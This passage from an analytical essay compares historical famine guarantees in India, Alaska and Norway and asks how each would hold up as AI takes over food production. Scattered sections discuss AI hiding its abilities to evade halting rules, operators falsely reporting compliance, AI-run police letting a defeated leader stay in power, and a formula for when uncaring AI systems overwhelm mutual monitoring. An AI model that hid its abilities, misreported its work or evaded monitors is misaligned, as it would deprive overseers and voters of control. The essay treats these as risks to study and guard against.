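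### Votes that reach the food supply

Voting out a government protects people from famine only if the next government can change who gets food. Voters in Bihar and Malawi could replace their leaders, but others controlled much of the food they needed. If AI systems ran the food supply, voters everywhere could face the same problem.

If AI ran farms and deliveries for human owners, a new government could tax the owners and buy food for people without incomes, or order the system to supply a neglected district, without knowing how to run the farms or deliveries itself. Either measure would work only while the owners obeyed the law and the government had some way to make them. A country that imported its food from a foreign AI company would have less control, much like Malawi with its donors. If the AI were independent, electing a new government might not change food deliveries at all.

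A country could test whether voters still control the food supply before a crisis occurs. After an election, the new government could order a modest change, such as 5% more grain for one region, and inspectors independent of the operator could weigh what arrived. If the operator reported full compliance but the extra grain never came, voters would know they had lost control.

### Reporters who can see inside

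Reporters in Bengal could compare prices in the market and see people dying in the street. An AI-run system might deliver food straight to homes and charge each household a different price. A family the system cut off would then be hard to notice, because there would be no empty shop or queue to photograph.

To give an early warning, reporters would need to know how much food was in store and how much reached each district. They would also need to see the instructions people had given the system, so that they could tell a fault from a deliberate decision. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without AI help. Reporters could use AI to search delivery records for households that had stopped receiving food, but if they relied on the food supplier's own model, its errors or its owner's interests could affect both the deliveries and the reporting.

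Formal access would not be enough. The World Peace Foundation finds that authorities try to block or manipulate famine-warning systems almost everywhere these systems operate. Reporters would therefore need evidence that the operator could not alter, such as weighed samples from warehouses and surveys of what households had eaten. Besley and Burgess's results suggest that some reporters should be local and write in the languages that poor people read.

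### Whether votes depend on labour

Kulveit and colleagues think automation could leave voters with little influence even if elections continue, because politicians would lose little by ignoring them once the state no longer needed their work, taxes or military service.

Labour plays no part in Besley and Burgess's model, in which politicians help poor people because they want to stay in office and poor people can vote. A landless labourer's vote counts as much in a drought, when no farmer wants to hire him, as in a good year. Indian states responded to such voters, and elected governments still pay pensions to people who no longer work.

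But the model assumes that a government leaves office when it loses. In practice, a defeated government leaves because it needs the work of soldiers, police and officials, who refuse to keep it in power. If machines did that work and obeyed whoever was in office, a defeated leader might be able to stay. Votes can therefore protect people whose labour nobody wants, but that protection still depends on the labour of the people who enforce the result. The evidence from oil states, where governments need little tax from their citizens, is too disputed to settle how much this matters.

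Researchers could repeat the Indian study as automation spreads, comparing regions where workers pay most of the taxes with regions where AI companies do. If help for people without incomes rose as much with turnout and local news in both, that would favour the view that votes have power of their own. If politicians in the automated regions stopped responding to turnout even though elections continued, that would favour the view of Kulveit and colleagues. The most telling test would be a government losing an election in a country where machines did most of the work of the police and army. If it left on time and its successor's orders changed who received food, that would be better evidence for the power of votes than any handover so far.

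## Which guarantees of food have held, and why

Voters can replace a government that neglects the hungry, but the next one still needs a way to get food to people quickly. Some governments have therefore promised in advance to provide people with food, work or money. To judge such a guarantee, it helps to ask whether it kept people fed, what made those in charge honour it, and whether that reason would still apply if nobody needed people's labour.

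### How India's Famine Codes worked

After several famines in British India, an official commission proposed in 1880 that every province adopt a Famine Code, a set of standing instructions for recognising and relieving a famine. *Famine Prevention in India* (Drèze, 1988) explains the reasoning. Drought put farm labourers out of work, and in 1861 an official had already described India's famines as "rather famines of work than of food". If the government paid labourers a wage, traders could bring them food on the new railways.

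Local officials had to watch for crop failures, rising prices, unusual migration and families selling their possessions. When these signs appeared, they opened a few test works, which offered hard labour for low pay. If crowds came, the government was supposed to declare a famine and provide jobs near home for everyone who asked, usually on roads or canals. People who could not work received free food or money.

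The labour requirement also let officials identify who needed help. They could not investigate millions of applicants, so they relied on people with better options to stay away. Earlier schemes had made people walk long distances or live in a camp to get relief, but some died rather than accept those terms, and later commissions rejected such conditions.

The codes tied the relief wage to the price of food:

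*relief wage = daily ration of grain × local price of grain*

If the price doubled, the wage doubled too, so a day's relief work still bought the same amount of food. The table applies the formula to the rice prices Sen collected in Birbhum, with an assumed ration of one and a quarter seers (about 1.2 kilograms).

| | Price of a seer of rice (rupees) | Farm wage (rupees) | Relief wage under the formula (rupees) |
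|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| May 1943 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| December 1943 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

In December 1941 a labourer would have earned twice as much on a farm as on relief work. By November 1942 relief work would have paid more, and a year later farm work would again have paid more. Labourers would have joined and left the relief works as pay changed, without any official deciding who was poor.

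From 1880 to 1896 officials largely kept local crop failures from turning into famines. The codes did not prevent the great famines of 1896–97 and 1899–1900, which Drèze attributes partly to very low relief wages, epidemics and the government's refusal to restrict grain exports or arrange imports. India then had few famines until 1943, although official figures show food production per person falling by about a third over the same half-century. Those figures are unreliable, but they make it unlikely that famines became rarer because harvests improved.

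Early relief may have kept deaths down during a crisis in the Bombay region in 1905–06. Farm output fell to about a quarter of normal, yet the death rate fell from more than 40 per 1,000 to between 32 and 35. The demographer Tim Dyson, in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia*, cites research that attributes much of the drop in deaths to generous relief. Hot, dry weather may also have helped by killing the fleas that spread plague.

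Historians have not settled why British officials wanted to prevent famine. Drèze mentions compassion, opinion in Britain, fear of unrest and a wish to protect tax revenue. The last two would matter less to a government that did not need its subjects' work and could easily suppress a revolt.

### Why Bengal did not use its code

Bengal's governor said the province had too little food to follow its Famine Code in 1943, but Drèze writes that the government deliberately ignored the code for political reasons. Ó Gráda accepts that food was lacking, and reports that the minister responsible for food appointed an expert to devise a gruel with as little rice as possible. Relief works opened near Dacca in March, but they were small.

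The two explanations point to different weaknesses. A government can avoid its obligations if they begin only when it declares an emergency. Bihar's government did much the same in 1967, when it delayed its declaration for almost two months after conditions met its own criteria. A law could instead require relief to start whenever the price of grain passed a set level. But that would not have solved Bengal's other problem, because people paid a wage tied to food prices still need food to buy. If no extra rice arrives, higher wages push up the price of rice, which raises wages again.

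Dyson estimates from registration records for all of Bengal that the famine killed 1.8 to 2.1 million people. Sen based his estimate of about 3 million on less complete records.

### Five million people on relief works

Maharashtra, in western India, had three droughts in a row from 1970. By 1972–73 it was producing less than half as much cereal as five years earlier. The state's chief minister promised work to everyone who wanted it. Relief works employed nearly five million people a day at their peak in May 1973, and provided about a billion days of work in a year. In Bhir, one of the worst-hit districts, more than a third of the rural population took part.

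The pay was very low. A day's wage of about 1.90 rupees bought a little less than a kilogram of grain, not much better than the 0.6 kilograms that a Birbhum labourer's wage bought in May 1943. But relief workers could earn it every day, and several members of a family could work, with women often outnumbering men. In 46 of 70 villages that one researcher surveyed in the drought area, relief wages made up more than half of all income.

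Ration shops were supposed to sell each person 12 kilograms of grain a month, but they supplied less than 4. India had banned private grain trade between states, so traders smuggled in much of the rest. Drèze's figures suggest that they may have brought in as much as 2.5 million tonnes, more than the government delivered. Officials mostly tolerated this. One official told Drèze that he had feared riots and so had seized a load of government grain travelling by rail to another state.

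Food was still short, but people shared the shortage fairly evenly. The table shows cereal consumption in rural parts of the ten worst-hit districts.

| | Kilograms per person per month, 1967–68 | 1972–73 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large farmers | 15.6 | 12.8 | −18% |
| Small farmers | 13.4 | 11.1 | −17% |
| Farm labourers | 14.5 | 11.5 | −21% |
| Industrial workers | 13.2 | 12.0 | −9% |
| Everyone | 14.0 | 11.7 | −16% |

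Relief wages let labourers keep buying grain, which helped push up its price. Farmers who had lost their crops had to buy grain too, and many ate less rather than sell their land or animals. The higher price worked like a tax on everyone who bought food, but the labourers had wages to help them pay it. Drèze warns that relief wages might not work if the food supply fell by 30% or 50%, because too few people could safely eat less.

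Estimates of the deaths vary. The rural death rate averaged 14.0 per 1,000 from 1968 to 1971, rose to 14.5 in 1972 and fell to 13.1 in 1973. A second official figure for 1973 is 15.6, but the statisticians said to treat it with caution. In a rural population of 35 million, this higher rate would mean about 57,000 more deaths than usual. Devereux's list of twentieth-century famines gives 130,000, which is more than either rate implies. Dyson suggests that relief may even have brought the death rate below normal. On any of these estimates, the share of the population that died because of the crisis was less than a tenth of Bengal's.

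Drèze attributes the state's effort to pressure from several sources. Legislators asked 696 questions about the drought in 1973 alone, and newspapers covered it closely. Labourers, especially women, stopped officials' jeeps and surrounded government offices to demand work. Young administrators also saw a chance to build their reputations. Bihar's government faced less effective pressure in 1967, and its relief works employed about an eighth as large a share of the population.

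### When work is not worth offering

Much of the relief work in Maharashtra was of little use. Workers broke nearly 30 million cubic metres of stone for roads, and the stone took years to use up. The state could therefore feed people through work without needing most of what they produced.

The labour still had a purpose, because it identified people in need and gave them a reason to leave once farmers were hiring again. If AI did nearly all paid work, almost everyone without property would need relief, and they would have no other jobs to return to at harvest time. Under the same rule, the state would have to pay them to break stones indefinitely. It could give them the same money without requiring the work, but it might then lose the support of taxpayers who are willing to fund relief only if recipients work for it.

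India's later job guarantee also had to accommodate employers' need for labour. A 2005 law entitled every rural household to 100 days of paid work a year. In December 2025 parliament replaced it with a scheme that promises 125 days but stops the work for 60 days a year around sowing and harvest, so that farmers can find labourers.

### Grain as a legal right

India also guarantees food to people who do no work for it. In 2001 the People's Union for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, sued the government because people in drought-stricken Rajasthan were going hungry while public granaries held more than 40 million tonnes of grain. The Supreme Court treated the case as a matter of the constitutional right to life. That November it turned eight existing food programmes into legal entitlements and ordered states to provide cooked lunches in primary schools. It later appointed commissioners to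 check whether states obeyed.

The National Food Security Act of 2013 put much of this into law. It entitles up to 75% of the rural population and 50% of the urban population to subsidised grain from the public distribution system, India's network of ration shops. Most recipients get 5 kilograms each a month, and each of the poorest households gets 35 kilograms. The grain has been free since 2023, and about 800 million people receive it.

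Five kilograms of grain a month provides about 570 kilocalories a day, a little over a quarter of what a person needs. The ration makes it easier to survive on a very low income, but nobody could live on the grain alone.

The act's coverage still depends on the 2011 census, because India postponed the next one. In 2020 Drèze and two other economists estimated that this left out more than 100 million people who should have qualified. Grain also disappears on the way to the shops. Drèze and Reetika Khera put the loss at 54% in 2004–05 and 42% in 2011–12, and a Delhi research institute put it at 28% in 2022–23. In 2017 an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand died after officials had cancelled her family's ration card, reportedly because the family had not linked it to a biometric ID. Her mother said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria.

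The act also excuses the government from claims when war, flood, drought, fire, cyclone or earthquake disrupts the supply of grain, which is when people might most need it. Under the Famine Codes, by contrast, a drought brought the guarantee into force.

Courts and voters have helped keep the government supplying grain to the poor, and both would keep their formal power if employers stopped needing workers. Farmers also defend the system, because the government buys much of their wheat and rice at guaranteed prices. In 2020 and 2021 farmers camped outside Delhi for more than a year, partly because they feared losing those purchases, and parliament repealed the laws they opposed. If a few companies ran the farms with AI, they might still want a guaranteed buyer, but the government would then depend on them for the grain it had promised to the poor.

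### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

Alaska and Norway both used oil income to buy assets for the public. Alaskans created their Permanent Fund by constitutional amendment in 1976, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, with no work requirement.

Alaska's constitution prevents politicians from spending the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, but it does not protect the dividend. Voters protected the dividend for a long time. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to the amount set by the legal formula, because legislators had to approve the money each year.

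Alaska's politicians have set the dividend below the formula amount in most years since. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, about a quarter of the formula amount. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and prices have more than tripled since then. Alaska has no state income tax, and its politicians found it easier to cut the dividend than to introduce one.

Norway's fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, but citizens own no individual shares in it and receive no dividend. The government transfers money from the fund to its budget to help pay for pensions, health care and other services. Under a guideline that parliament accepted in 2001, the government should spend only the fund's expected return, now estimated at 3% a year, or about $10,700 per person. Parliament needs only an ordinary vote to exceed the guideline or change how it spends the money,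 and spending did exceed it during the pandemic in 2020.

Norwegians receive no payment that politicians could cut, but they also have no personal claim if parliament decides to spend the money on something else. Alaskans receive a visible payment, which politicians have cut anyway. The principal of Alaska's fund has the strongest legal protection in either arrangement, because politicians cannot spend it without asking the voters. A national AI fund could protect both its principal and a minimum dividend in this way, and tie the minimum to food prices so that inflation would not erode it.

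Both funds pay out whether or not anyone needs the recipients' labour, but they depend on the state owning something valuable. Alaska owned the land under its largest oilfield, and Norway's state owned the oil under the sea, so each government had a share of the oil income to save. A government that owned no part of the AI economy would first have to tax it or buy a stake in it. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base companies' contributions on their sales within a country, so that they could not avoid paying by moving their capital abroad.

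### Protecting the industries that serve people

Critch's proposal to protect the industries that serve people relies on companies' self-interest as well as on governments. A company that sells food or medicine to people loses its customers if they die or become destitute. Critch therefore wants such companies to gain enough from AI over the next few years to become a powerful lobby for keeping people alive, and has started a health care business partly for this reason.

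Farming shows that an industry can keep its political power after most workers have left it. The European Union spends almost a third of its budget on agriculture, which produces less than 2% of its economic output. But farmers want customers who can pay, including those who don't use the crops for food. More than a third of American maize is made into fuel ethanol, partly because politicians from farming states defend a law that requires fuel companies to use it. If data centres paid more for crops or land than people could, a farm lobby might side with the data centres.

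Food stamps are a better example of what Critch hopes for. Since 1973 the United States Congress has usually put them in the same bill as farm subsidies, which gave legislators from cities and farming areas a reason to vote for each other's programmes. The arrangement gave farmers customers and poor people food. But in 2025 Congress raised farm subsidies while cutting planned spending on food stamps by about $187 billion over ten years. It also required more adults to work or train to receive food stamps, a condition that would be hard to meet if AI had taken most jobs.

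AI could also run the protected industries. A law protecting hospitals and farms would not necessarily keep people in control of them or ensure that patients and shoppers could pay. Critch accepts that people would need to keep some economic or political power for the plan to work. To guarantee food, the law would have to protect customers' incomes as well as companies' sales.

### Using leverage while people still have it

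Mohseni ends *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* with six recommendations:

- monitor how much AI depends on people, as well as how capable it is;
- keep the ability to impose costs on AI if bargaining fails;
- commit AI to future terms while people can still halt its development;
- avoid a rule that halts AI on the basis of its capability alone;
- penalise uncaring systems enough to stop them from spreading, and use monitors from outside the AI population;
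- ask who benefits from control of computing, as well as whether it makes AI safer.

A government could measure how much an AI depends on people by estimating how long chip factories, power stations and data centres would keep running if everyone who worked there went home. If that time rose from a week to a year, people would have lost much of their leverage, even if the AI's test scores had not changed. The percentage of jobs that robots can do would be a poor measure. If robots can do 99 of the 100 jobs that keep a power station running, but the station stops within a week unless a person does the last one, the AI still depends on people almost completely.

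This measure could also help with the fourth recommendation, which is meant to stop AI systems from hiding their abilities. A capable AI would find it harder to hide a fleet of repair robots, or a factory that no longer needed staff, than to hide its abilities. Halting rules that took account of physical independence would therefore be harder to evade, though an AI could still hide designs for machines it had not yet built.

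People need to make agreements early because the terms reflect each side's bargaining power at the time. But early agreements can still be broken. The Sioux signed their 1868 treaty from a strong position, and Congress broke it once the Sioux could no longer resist. Alaska's constitutional limit has held for half a century, while courts and voters have remained able to enforce it. An early agreement with an AI would need an enforcer that could still act after people had lost their bargaining power.

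Mohseni's advice about monitors has a mathematical basis. Suppose AI systems monitor one another, and uncaring ones never report an uncaring system. As these systems spread, fewer honest monitors remain, and detection gets worse. The uncaring systems take over once their share of all systems passes

*tipping point = 1 − x / (σ × q)*

where *x* is the share of resources that caring systems leave to people, *σ* is the fraction of its resources that an uncaring system loses when caught, and *q* is the chance of catching it when every monitor is honest. If caring systems leave people 20%, and monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and take half their resources, the tipping point is 20%. If monitors take everything from those they catch, it rises to 60%. Human inspectors would avoid this particular problem as long as they could understand what they were inspecting.

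The recommendation about computing reflects the danger that a few chip companies would control a chokepoint and keep the benefits for themselves. Alaska and Norway avoided this danger because the public owned the oil. A government could similarly take a stake in chip factories or power supplies while it can still set the terms, though citizens would then depend on the government to share the income.

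### The cost of protection and the problem of rivals

All these safeguards use resources that could go to other things, which matters most if it slows growth year after year. If protecting farmland reduced a country's output by 4% but did not change its growth rate, a rival without the protection would stay about 4% ahead. But if the two economies started at the same size, and the protected one grew by 9% a year and the rival by 10%, the rival would be 58% larger after 50 years. The rival might use the difference to buy land, pay for weapons or attract the protected country's companies.

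A country that fears falling behind may therefore weaken its guarantee even if its citizens support it. Governments could agree on minimum protections, as they have on some taxes, but each would have reason to cheat. Growiec and colleagues similarly argue that basic income and universal basic capital would work better if countries coordinated. Food stocks and the ability to run farms and power stations by hand are an exception, because they make a country safer whatever its rivals do.

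The table applies the three questions to each safeguard and gives estimates of how well it would work at each level of AI control. The last three columns are judgements based on the assumption that the country does not abandon the safeguard to keep up with rivals.

| Safeguard | Did it keep people fed? | Why did those in charge honour it? | Would that reason survive without labour? | People decide, with AI's help | AI runs production for owners | Independent AI |
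|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed public work | Mostly in Maharashtra; not in Bengal | Protest, press and votes | Partly | Strong | Weak | Fails unless the AI supplies food |
| India's food law | Partly | Courts, votes and farmers | Mostly | Strong | Moderate, if the state can get grain | Fails unless the AI supplies food |
| Alaska's dividend | It added to incomes | Voters, until budgets tightened | Yes, but it did not prevent cuts | Moderate | Moderate | Fails unless the AI respects property |
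| Norway's fund | Indirectly, through public services | Votes and political custom | Probably | Strong | Strong, while courts protect ownership | Fails unless the AI respects property |
| Protected industries | Untested as a guarantee | Lobbying by companies | Only while people can pay | Moderate | Weak without income support | Probably fails |
| Ability to impose costs | Sometimes, but it can provoke an attack | Fear of loss | Yes, if threats keep pace with AI | Moderate | Moderate | Weak, and weaker as AI grows |
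| Early commitments | Sometimes | Courts or other enforcers | Only if the enforcer survives | Strong | Moderate | Works only if they still bind the AI |
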